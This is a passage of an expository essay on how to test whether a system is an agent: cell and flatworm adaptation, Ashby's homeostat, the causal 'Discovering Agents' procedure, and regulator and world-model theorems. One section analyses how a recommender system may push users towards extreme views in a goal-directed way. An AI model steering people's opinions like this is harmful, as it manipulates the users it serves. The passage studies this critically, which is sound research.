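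The researchers also checked for a hidden signal by swapping the two enzyme genes, so that the red set now made glutamine and the green set protected the cells from the drug. The cells' responses swapped too. A hidden link between the liquid and the old switches would have turned on the wrong set. The cells' final state depended on what the enzymes did for them.

Kashiwagi and colleagues explain this with a model of the form

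dx/dt = f(x, A) + η.

Here x is the levels of the gene products, and A is the cell's general activity, which is high when the cell is growing well. The term f pulls x towards one of the two stable states, more strongly when A is high. The last term, η, is random fluctuation, which doesn't disappear when A falls. In the wrong state, the cell's activity drops, f weakens, and the fluctuations move the gene levels about. If the levels happen to reach the right state, activity recovers and f holds them there. In one simulated run, the gene levels first went the wrong way and activity fell almost to zero, but they reached the right state about 1,000 steps after the environment changed.

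This is much like Ashby's outer loop, with random fluctuation in place of the stepping switch. The measured relative spread between cells narrowed as they approached the useful state, which fits the model but doesn't prove that the cells switched this way.

It is also unclear how much natural bacteria rely on such a mechanism. *A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation* argues that they must have something beyond ready-made circuits, because *E. coli* can grow in hundreds of different conditions but has fewer than a few hundred signalling genes. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a modest number of signals could combine to cover many conditions. Ashby calculated that ten of his step-like switches, with two positions each, give more than a thousand combinations.

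The artificial bacteria had only two useful states to find, and the researchers had built both. A harder test would use a problem whose solution nobody had built into the cells.

### Yeast with a misplaced gene

*Synthetic Gene Recruitment Reveals Adaptive Reprogramming of Gene Regulation in Yeast* (Stolovicki, Dror and colleagues, 2006) came closer to this. Yeast needs the gene *HIS3* to make histidine, a building block of proteins. The researchers replaced the gene's normal controls with those of the system that yeast uses to digest the sugar galactose. That system strongly represses its genes when glucose is available. A yeast cell given glucose but no histidine would therefore shut down a gene it needed to survive.

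The researchers kept the yeast in a chemostat, a vessel where fresh liquid constantly flows in and old liquid flows out, to follow the cells over long periods. After the switch to glucose, a large fraction of the cells adapted and grew, and their descendants inherited the adapted state. The researchers attribute this to many individual cells responding to the change, because a few cells with a rare advantage could not account for it.

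Stern, Dror and colleagues (2007), in *Genome-wide transcriptional plasticity underlies cellular adaptation to novel challenge*, used the same rewired yeast to test whether a useful change in gene activity has to be "pre-designed" by evolution. The yeast suited this question because their ancestors are very unlikely to have met a situation in which glucose switched off their supply of histidine. Katzir, Stolovicki and colleagues (2012), in *Cellular Plasticity Enables Adaptation to Unforeseen Cell-Cycle Rewiring Challenges*, connected *HIS3* to the cell cycle and reported that yeast could adapt to that change too.

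These experiments are better evidence of a new policy than the bacterial one, because the researchers gave the cells a problem without a solution. But the adapted state is inherited, which makes the results harder to interpret. Cells can pass on a pattern of gene activity or a mutation, and later work on rewired yeast has examined what mutations contributed. If a mutation produces the recovery, variation and selection have changed the lineage, and the individual cell need not have adapted.

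### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Flatworm experiments largely avoid this difficulty because researchers can follow a single worm. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, studied *Dugesia japonica*, a freshwater flatworm that can regrow lost body parts. They put worms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. The worms' heads disintegrated, but while still in the solution the worms grew new heads that tolerated the barium.

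The researchers compared gene activity in the adapted and normal worms and found relatively few differences. But a worm that has just grown a head will differ from one that hasn't, even without barium in the water. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, point out that the earlier study had no control for this. The earlier study also pooled the worms' genetic material, so it could not show whether individual worms had found different solutions.

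Kapsetaki and colleagues kept 50 worms in separate dishes of dilute barium chloride. Some died, but most lost their heads and regrew them. After 23 days, the researchers examined 12 recovered worms, along with six undisturbed worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in ordinary water. Of nearly 40,000 genes, 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the undisturbed ones. Of these, 42 also differed in the worms that had regrown from tails, so the other 90 seem specific to barium.

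If each of those 90 genes could be in one of two states, there would be about 10²⁷ combinations. Many might work, but a worm that tried them blindly could test only a tiny fraction in 23 days. By Ashby's reasoning, something must have narrowed the search.

The worms' similarity supports the same conclusion. Ten of the 12 had much the same pattern of gene activity. The other two had a different one, but two worms are too few to establish a second solution. Worms that searched independently and at random would probably have ended up with more varied patterns. Some of the genes that were more active in the larger group are involved in responses to heavy metals, and barium is a heavy metal. The worms may therefore have used defences that had already evolved, even if their ancestors had never lived in barium chloride. Or they may have searched, but only among a few patterns that their gene networks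 make easy to reach.

### A robot with its eyes swapped

In a simulation, the researcher knows the system's whole history and can check whether it has met a problem before. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated a robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network, and used artificial evolution to find networks that drove it towards lights. He also selected for networks in which every neuron's activity stayed within a certain range. A rule changed the strength of a neuron's connections only when its activity left that range. The range served the same purpose as the limits in the homeostat.

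Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change none of the networks had experienced during their evolution. A light on the left now stimulated the sensor for the right, so the robot turned away from lights. This disturbed the activity of its neurons, their connections began to change, and in successful cases the robot eventually approached lights again.

The robot found a new way of reaching lights by itself, but its recovery depended on a link that evolution had already made between reaching lights and keeping its neurons stable. Its connections changed in response to the neurons' activity, not to its distance from the light, so in principle the neurons could have settled down while the robot drove in circles. Stability and approaching lights tended to go together because Di Paolo had selected for both at the same time.

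### If a machine passes, what has it proved?

The homeostat is an obvious problem for the view that adaptation is sufficient for agency. It is made of magnets, switches and troughs of water, yet it changes its policy after a failure and recovers. According to TIME's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby contrasted it with calculating machines, which only carry out instructions in predetermined ways. But the homeostat's behaviour also results from fixed physical laws.

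A defender of the test could deny that the homeostat ever changes its policy. If the tester counts the positions of its four switches as part of its state, along with the angles of its four magnets, a single unchanging rule covers everything it does. Ashby recognized that its pattern of behaviour appears to change only to an observer who watches the magnets but not the switches.

This defence would also disqualify animals. A rat learns to press a pedal that stops an electric shock because something in its brain changes. If the tester includes the brain's connections in the rat's state, the rat may also follow one unchanging rule, and no learner in a physical world would ever pass. It is more useful to define policy as whatever stays constant while the system is succeeding and changes when it fails. By that definition, both the rat and the homeostat adapt, so a mechanical system can adapt.

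In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) accept that designed systems can be highly adaptive but argue that this does not make them autonomous. They write that if a designer has specified everything about a system and it cannot rebuild itself, it can follow only the laws in its design. It may change with experience, but at some level it meets a limit imposed from outside. In the homeostat, these limits include the 25 settings on each switch, the angle at which the switch moves and the central position to which the magnets return, all of which Ashby chose. The machine can find a new way to hold its magnets at the centre, but it can't come to hold them anywhere else.

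Organisms did not choose their limits either, since they inherit their bodies and ways of learning. Di Paolo and Iizuka answer that an organism continually produces itself through its own activity, so its limits result partly from what it does. Experiments on adaptation alone cannot settle this claim, because it concerns where the goal and the boundary come from.

### Can an environment be new?

Probably no environment is ever completely new, either. One that differed in every respect would have different chemistry and physics, and nothing could survive in it long enough to adapt. Any environment in which a system succeeds must resemble in some ways the ones that shaped it, so a critic can always suspect that the system already had the successful response. The flatworms are an example of how hard it can be to rule this out afterward.

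The experimenter only needs to break the particular match that might explain the system's success, not make the environment completely new. Suppose a red light means food on the left for half of the animals and food on the right for the other half. No fixed rule that connects the red light to one side can succeed in both halves. If animals from the same stock learn to go to the correct side in each half, their success must depend on what happened when they tried. Kashiwagi and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the enzyme genes, and so did Ashby when he reversed a connection that the homeostat had just adapted to.

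A critic can still propose a longer fixed rule that passes the test when there are only two possible answers, such as "go left, and if there is no food, go right from then on". The experimenter can respond by adding more possible answers, changing the correct one repeatedly or combining several changes at once, so that a ready-made list of responses would have to be very long. The homeostat with its glass fibre did well by this standard, since Ashby had not thought of the fibre when he set the switches. But its general rule, to change settings whenever a magnet swings too far, was the same before and after. Even a system that could revise that rule would need another rule for revising it, or would have to revise it by chance.

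## The adaptation test as a causal experiment

Ashby could see whether the homeostat recovered when he reversed one of its connections. A tester may also want to know which part of a system makes the decisions and what the decisions are for. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental procedure for finding out both. The procedure relies on the paper's definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

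Kenton and colleagues contrast agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that charges the most profitable price may fit its circumstances just as well, but it would probably charge something else if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition concerns what a system would do in other conditions, so recording what it actually does isn't enough to apply it. They make this objection to a test for agents by Laurent Orseau and others. The test measures how much a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour, so it might count the rock as an agent.

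### Graphs, interventions and mechanisms

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For example, low air pressure brings storms and also moves the needle of a barometer, so there are arrows from pressure to both. To check for an arrow from the needle to the storm, an experimenter can *intervene* by moving the needle by hand. No storm follows, so the graph has no arrow from the needle to the storm.

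In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The graph is

D → X → U.

D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square it ends up in, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

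The arrows alone don't specify p, q or the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on the variables that directly influence it. X̃ is the state of the ice, which fixes p. Ũ is the rule for placing the cheese, which fixes q, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

The experimenter can now intervene in two ways. One is to lift the mouse into the left-hand square once, after it has made its choice. This changes X but not the ice, and the mouse could not have allowed for it. The other is to change the ice for every run from now on. This changes X̃, and a mouse that goes through many runs can learn about it. The adaptation test uses lasting changes like this because a system that does not respond to something it could not have known about may still be adaptive.

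Researchers who use causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others. For example, air temperature depends on altitude by the same physical law in flat and mountainous countries. The mouse violates this assumption because a lasting change to the ice can change the mouse's policy. In the graph, this adaptation appears as an arrow from one mechanism to another.

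### Working out the mouse's best choice

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

Replacing p or q with its complement gives these results:

| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
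|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

The advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above a half or both below it. Changing either number to its complement makes left the better choice, but changing both leaves right better. An experimenter who altered the ice and moved the cheese at the same time would therefore see no response even from a perfectly adaptive mouse. A change too small to make left the better choice would also produce no response. If q fell from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would still succeed 55 per cent of the time and going left 45 per cent.

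Suppose that q changes from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse keeps going right. Its success rate falls from 70 to 30 per cent. Its policy may be as fixed as the size of the rock, or the mouse may not have discovered that the cheese has moved. It may also never have been seeking the cheese, and may go right for another reason, such as the right-hand square being warmer.

Changing the ice would help identify a mouse that wants warmth. If p is 0.25, choosing left is the best way to reach the right-hand square, so this mouse would switch direction even though it ignored the cheese. A mouse that had plenty of time to learn about both changes and responded to neither would give no evidence that it acts to get the cheese or to be in a particular position.

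### Reading decisions and goals off the graph

The full procedure has four steps:

1. List the ordinary variables and give each one a mechanism variable.
2. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, vary the first while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the second changes. Do this for every pair.
3. Find out which arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*, using the conditions below.
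4. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from W̃ to Ṽ, label V a decision and W a goal of that decision. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any other ordinary variable.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects any other ordinary variable.

To remove a variable's effects, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it influences so that they no longer depend on it. These changes also last, so the system can learn about them.

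The condition on W separates what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means. A mouse that wants warmth would keep adjusting, so for that mouse the position is the goal. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets the condition automatically, because nothing else in the graph depends on U.

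The condition on V excludes changes that happen regardless of their effects. A wooden door may start to stick after its owner moves it to a damp climate, but it would stick just as badly if nothing depended on whether it opened. The mouse, by contrast, would have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved if its choice had no effect on where it ended up. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets both conditions, so D is a decision and U is its goal.

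The adaptation test is more specific than Flint's idea of retargetability. Kenton and colleagues point out that changing almost any variable in an optimizing system changes where it ends up, so we can't tell which part is the agent just from the fact that the system can be redirected.

The procedure also separates directed influence from side effects. Critics worry that online recommendation systems push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and others proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. An ordinary graph of this design suggests that the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

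But engineers commonly build such a user model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the records would change, which would change the model's predictions and then the system's policy. The ordinary graph leaves out this path from how recommendations affect people to what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way after all. A user model built by another method might not create this path, so the conclusion depends on how the engineers built the model.

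### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph, including which variables are decisions and which are goals, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one goal.
2. After any change of mechanisms, every agent makes the best choice open to it in every situation.
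3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them by the same order of preference.
4. Terminal arrows lead only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

The theorem is of limited help with disputed cases. It assumes that everything in the world is either a perfect decision-maker or something that never adapts for the sake of its effects, and it guarantees that the procedure will tell the two apart. The guarantee doesn't cover an organism that adapts slowly and imperfectly.

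Without these assumptions, the procedure can still detect a decision under weaker conditions. The graph must include the goal or a step on the way to it, and the goal must matter enough to shape the system's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that alters the best policy and to which the system can respond. Kenton and colleagues warn that the procedure may then produce false positives.

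For example, when the cheese reaches the mouse wherever it stands, both directions are equally good. If a mouse that only wanted cheese broke the rule about ties and happened to turn the other way whenever the ice changed, the experimenter would wrongly infer that it cared about its position for its own sake.

The procedure can also miscount agents. If a robot helps a person and the two have exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can miss an agent whose policy benefits that agent only because of how other people respond. Suppose a restaurant guest cares only about the service and tips according to how good it was. Waiters who know this serve her better, but she leaves the tip after the meal, when it can't improve the service. Her tipping policy helps her, but the procedure misses this because it tests only for goals that the tip itself could affect.

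Systems that learn by trial and error pose a more awkward problem. Suppose someone disconnects one of the homeostat's units from its magnet, so that its settings no longer affect the magnet's position. If they hold the magnet at the centre, the switch stays still, but if they hold it at 60 degrees, the switch keeps stepping through settings that cannot move the magnet back. The unit's policy still responds to the magnet's position even though its output has no effect. This violates the condition that V must stop responding, so the unit's output does not count as a decision. Yet the homeostat satisfies the informal definition, because it changes its policy when its actions begin to have different effects.

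A rat that tries one thing after another to escape a shock it can't stop would violate the condition at first. It could still pass, because it may eventually give up, and Kenton and colleagues measure a policy only once learning has settled. The homeostat would never stop adjusting. The formal procedure is therefore stricter than the definition in words, because it also requires a system to stop adjusting when adjusting doesn't help.

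### How does a system learn of a change?

An experimenter can tell a person that the cheese has moved, but a mouse has to find out by trying. Even after q changes to 0.1, a mouse that keeps going right gets the cheese in about three runs out of ten, so it learns little from a few runs. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a settled policy exactly would take infinitely many runs. The experimenter therefore has to decide when the mouse has had enough time, and may mistake a slow learner for a system that cannot adapt.

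Learning can produce an arrow between mechanisms, as when a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines. The gambler's choice in the second round depends on which machine they played in the first and how much it paid, and the payment depended on how the owner had set the machines. If we leave the events of the first round out of the graph, an arrow remains from the machines' settings to the gambler's policy in the second round. If we then treat the two rounds as repetitions of the same situation, we get a graph in which the mechanism of the payment influences the mechanism of the choice. Nothing else in this graph depends on the payment, so the arrow is terminal.

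This derivation partly answers a criticism that Ryan Carey made in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, a forum post summarising the team's work. He accepted that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but doubted that there is an objectively right way to do this for a physical system. Does a spinal reflex count as a policy, for example? Tom Everitt, one of the team, agreed that the method relies on such a division but said that repetition supplies a natural one, in which whatever happens in a single round is an ordinary variable and whatever sets the pattern across rounds is a mechanism.

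The reply works for the gambler, but less well for anyone who can change a policy in the middle of a round. In the same discussion, Roman Leventov objected that people can abandon a policy after a single event, and that others who know this will plan for it, so the model would need arrows from single events to policies. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, that experimenters who have agreed on the variables and on how to change them can all observe whether the mouse switches, though they may disagree about which variables to include in the first place.

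Repetition also makes it harder to distinguish informing a system from modifying it. A mouse learns where the cheese has gone because its brain changes. A computer program may also switch direction if an engineer puts it through thousands of runs on altered ice and lets its parameters change. People would say that the mouse has learned and that the engineer has retrained the program, but both have adjusted to the same change through repeated experience. Whether the test classifies the program as an agent depends on whether the training counts as part of the program.

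### Does the creation process belong to the agent?

The thermostat connected to a cooler failed the third test because its rule stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues use a similar example and agree that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have made it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

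Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy's parameters usually stay frozen after training, so it keeps behaving the same way even if its actions begin to have different effects. In general, then, the policy is not an agent by itself. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

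The test helps explain why things suit their surroundings. The controller with its warning wire and the bacterium that prepares for maltose both succeed because someone or something else matched them to their surroundings. Everitt applies the idea to evolution as well. Asked by Carey about the spinal reflex, he said that a different evolutionary history would have given people a different reflex, so he credited evolution with the decision behind it. By that reasoning, the headless frog that wipes acid from its knee gets its agency from its ancestors.

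The procedure can also attribute a maker's decision to the thing made. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If a graph includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading its goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision instead, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer. But the label is a false positive for a reader who wants to know whether the thermometer is an agent.

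Leventov also objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with its creation process is a strange object. Allowing this combination also makes too many things count as agents. Suppose a plumber picks a rock from a heap because it fits a pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger rock, so the rock together with the process that put it there counts as an agent. The same is true of any spoon together with its maker. A rock of the same size that rolled into the pipe by accident would not qualify, and we couldn't discover the difference by examining the two rocks. The chosen rock counts as part of an agent only because of the plumber, who would have passed the test without it.

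It therefore matters whether the creation process is still running. If a company retrains a program every month on data about how people respond to it, the program and the training process together will adapt to future changes, so anyone predicting what the program will do next year should consider them together. The designers of a living-room thermostat finished their work long ago, so if someone reverses the heater tonight, nothing will redesign the thermostat before morning. A tester should fix a period of time as well as a boundary, and include only the processes that can respond within that period.

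Everitt suggested a similar distinction, though he called his thoughts on the subject half-developed. He wrote of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not merely inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably does not quite qualify. A tester needs this distinction to judge the system itself, and it agrees with the third test, in which the individual has to change its own policy.

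A system with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour. A program with the frozen rule "go right, but after five runs in a row without cheese, go left from then on" will eventually switch when the cheese moves, much as a language model can learn within a conversation. As with the homeostat, whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what the tester calls the policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* deals with this by grading kinds of adaptation. *Contextual* adaptation changes behaviour in response to recent circumstances. *Parametric* adaptation changes the rule itself, as when a robotic hand adjusts its grip after a finger stops responding properly. *Reflective* adaptation replaces the whole strategy, as when a person gives up trial and error and looks for a general rule.

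### Degrees of adaptation and collective agents

Other researchers have tried to measure adaptation instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) suggests measuring, in bits, how much a system's observations influence which policy it adopts. If a mouse is equally likely to adopt "go left" or "go right", and its past observations completely determine which, the measure is one bit. It is zero for a policy that never changes. But the measure doesn't depend on any goal, so a mouse that always learned to go away from the cheese would score just as high as one that always learned to go towards it.

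*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that does refer to goals. A system scores zero with respect to any variable it cannot influence. The measure can also exclude the system's own actions from the possible goals, because otherwise any system could get a perfect score for the goal of doing whatever it does.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses a similar loophole. If a system is indifferent between all outcomes, every policy is equally good for it, so even the rock is acting as well as possible. The paper calls such a system a trivial agent. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a high-level variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of its parts never respond to other mechanisms. Grouping parts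 together is therefore not always enough to create agency. The paper describes this result as only a first step towards a theory of when agency emerges.

Their main concern is with groups that act as a single agent. They examine a learning program with two parts, a case that Kenton and colleagues had left unresolved. The *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action, and the *actor* chooses the action with the highest prediction. The procedure identifies two agents, because the critic aims to predict accurately while the actor aims for a high prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its goal, yet the program as a whole clearly pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues observed that a simpler graph without the critic shows a single agent pursuing reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler graph is a valid summary of the detailed one, because corresponding interventions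 have the same results in both. The number of agents in the program thus depends on the level of detail, and both descriptions can be correct.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. When each country chose the median of its citizens' votes, the prediction error was 89 per cent smaller than the error from assuming no change. With a more elaborate voting method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, it was 95 per cent smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it was about 9 per cent larger.

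Jørgensen and colleagues intended the simulation as an illustration and kept it simple, giving countries preferences of the same mathematical form as their citizens'. A simulated country that followed the median vote responded to changes much as a single agent would. But a single-agent model failed to predict the responses of a country whose policy depended on which citizen happened to be in charge.

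## Whether a system that passes must contain a model of its environment

The second test did not distinguish between a controller whose heater is wired to a warning signal and one that calculates a forecast. Several theorems seem to avoid this problem because, under their assumptions, a system that succeeds must contain a model. The theorems differ in their assumptions and in their definitions of a model, and both differences affect what a tester can conclude from a system that anticipates or adapts.

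### How many responses a regulator needs

In 1956 Ashby published a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Suppose that a room starts at 20 °C, the weather removes 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and the heater can add either nothing or 2 degrees. The room then ends at one of these temperatures:

| Weather removes | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
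| 3 | 17 | 19 |

The best policy is to leave the heater off when the weather removes 0 or 1 degrees and to turn it on otherwise. The room then ends at 20 or 19. No policy can produce the same temperature in all weathers. The four temperatures in each column are different, so each heater setting can bring at most one kind of weather to a given temperature. Two settings can bring at most two kinds, and four kinds of weather therefore lead to at least two outcomes. In general, if no column contains the same outcome twice,

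number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. A heater that could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees could hold the room at 20 in all four kinds of weather.

A regulator can have enough responses without having a model. The homeostat, for example, had many settings but tried them blindly. A heater with four settings regulates badly if someone changes them at random. It holds the room at 20 degrees only if its setting matches the weather every time, and Ashby later argued that this match makes the regulator a model.

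### What the good regulator theorem proves

The argument appeared in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their set-up, the regulator's response R can depend on the state S of the system, and R and S together determine the outcome Z. They count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

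as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. They prove that the simplest regulators that achieve this minimum always give the same response to the same state.

The heater illustrates the proof. If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, the best policy leads to 20 and 19 degrees half the time each, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the heater instead comes on half the time when the weather removes 1 degree, the room also ends at 21 degrees in one case out of eight, and the entropy rises to about 1.41 bits. Mixing two responses that lead to different outcomes always gives a higher entropy than using the better one alone. If both lead to the same outcome, mixing them leaves the entropy unchanged but complicates the regulator unnecessarily. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to the same weather in the same way.

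Conant and Ashby treat the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each state, as a model of the system. This is a very weak sense of "model", because the rule may assign the same response to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. For example, in a cellar so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a heater that always kept the room at 40 °C would count as a perfect regulator.

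*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) says the word "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's original paper is wrong, because the proof leaves out regulators that are more complicated than they need to be. A forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

### When a regulator has to remember

The researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), after describing the original paper's title and summary as perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. In his version, the regulator first receives data about the system and can keep only a record of them. It is later given its task and must act using only the record and the task.

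A guard walks past ten doors and checks which are locked. Later, he has to fetch something from one of the rooms and decide whether to take a key. If it is always room 3, he needs to record only one bit, whether door 3 is locked. If it could be any room, and any combination of doors could be locked, he needs ten bits, and his notes then describe the whole corridor.

The theorem requires the regulator to act optimally and to keep no more information than it needs. The tasks must also vary enough that whenever two sets of data support different conclusions about the system, the best action differs in at least one task. The regulator's record of the data must then contain exactly what the data reveal about the system. If two sets of data support different conclusions, the regulator has to record them differently, or it would choose badly in some task. If they support the same conclusions, the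 same actions are best in every task, so a record that distinguished them would hold more information than the regulator needs.

In Wentworth's summary, an information bottleneck can force the use of a model. This is an advance on the 1970 theorem because a constant response no longer qualifies. But the result covers only ideal regulators, so it doesn't apply to a guard who also notes the colour of the doors or occasionally forgets a door. It also doesn't determine the form of the guard's record, which could be a drawing, a list or a code that nobody else can read.

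### The internal model principle

Engineers have a stricter result for controllers that remove an error completely. In the second test, the controller that regulated by error left the room at 17 degrees throughout the cold spell, because it could add 3 degrees only when the error was 3 degrees.

An engineer can solve this by giving the controller a memory, m, which starts at zero. If e is the error, 20 − T, the new rules are

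u(t) = e(t) + m(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + e(t) ÷ 4.

If the weather now removes 3 degrees at every step, the room goes from 20 to 17, 17, 17.75, 18.5, 19.06, 19.44 and back towards 20. Meanwhile m rises towards 3, until the memory alone supplies the heat that the room loses.

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham showed that a controller needs such a part. Their *internal model principle*, in its basic form, applies to linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. If a controller brings the error to zero for every disturbance of a certain type, and would still do so if the heater or the room changed slightly, it must contain a part that can produce a signal of the same type by itself.

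The reason is easiest to see for a constant disturbance. Once the error is zero, the controller has nothing to respond to, but it must keep supplying the right amount of heat for the weather. It therefore needs a quantity that stays at whatever value it has reached. The memory does this, because m(t+1) = m(t) when e is zero, and a constant disturbance follows the same rule. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

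The condition about slight changes is essential. The controller with the warning wire has no memory, but it also keeps the room at exactly 20 as long as the heater supplies all the heat it should. If the heater weakens to 90 per cent of that, this controller leaves the room a third of a degree too cold, while the one with the memory brings it back to 20. Its memory then settles at about 3.33, although the weather still removes only 3 degrees. The memory therefore corresponds to the weather only in being constant when the weather is, and does not measure it.

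This is a model in a precise sense, but it can consist of a single number, and many ordinary industrial controllers contain such a model. The principle also doesn't apply to a regulator that can tolerate a small error.

### Success in many environments

A system passes the third test by recovering in one new environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, worked out what follows if an agent does well after a very large range of changes. They make these assumptions:

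- The agent's decision affects its success but not the state of the environment. This fits a doctor making a diagnosis but not a thermostat.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The changes include fixing or shifting any variable in the environment, and choosing at random between such changes.
- Someone tells the agent which change has occurred, and it has to decide without practising.

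If the agent always makes the best decision, in almost all environments an observer can use its decisions to work out the causal graph of everything that affects its success, including the probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the errors in those probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the gap, and the graph may lack some weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

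The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent bets on whether an unreliable lamp is lit. An experimenter wants to know p, the chance that the lamp lights when someone sets the switch to "up". She announces that she will set the switch to "up" with probability q and will otherwise disconnect the lamp. The chance that the lamp is lit is then qp, so a perfect agent bets on "lit" when qp is more than a half. If the agent changes its bet when q is 0.625, the experimenter can calculate that p = 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

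She can test the "down" position by forcing the lamp on instead of disconnecting it, and might find a chance of 0.1. The difference between 0.8 and 0.1 shows that the switch affects the lamp. An agent that had only noticed that the two go together could not have placed all these bets correctly, because they would also go together if the lamp moved the switch.

The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information in a causal model. It doesn't follow that any part of the agent resembles a graph, since a sufficiently long table of announcements and bets would contain the same information.

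We also learn little from the theorem about the homeostat or the flatworms, which recovered from a few changes by methods that may have involved trial and error. A system that searches afresh in every environment may find the right policy in all of them, but it gets the information it needs from each environment during the search. The theorem fits Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor better. The doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment, and has to judge their risks without experimenting on them. To do this reliably for many treatments, the doctor must know how each treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

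Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends their result in this way.
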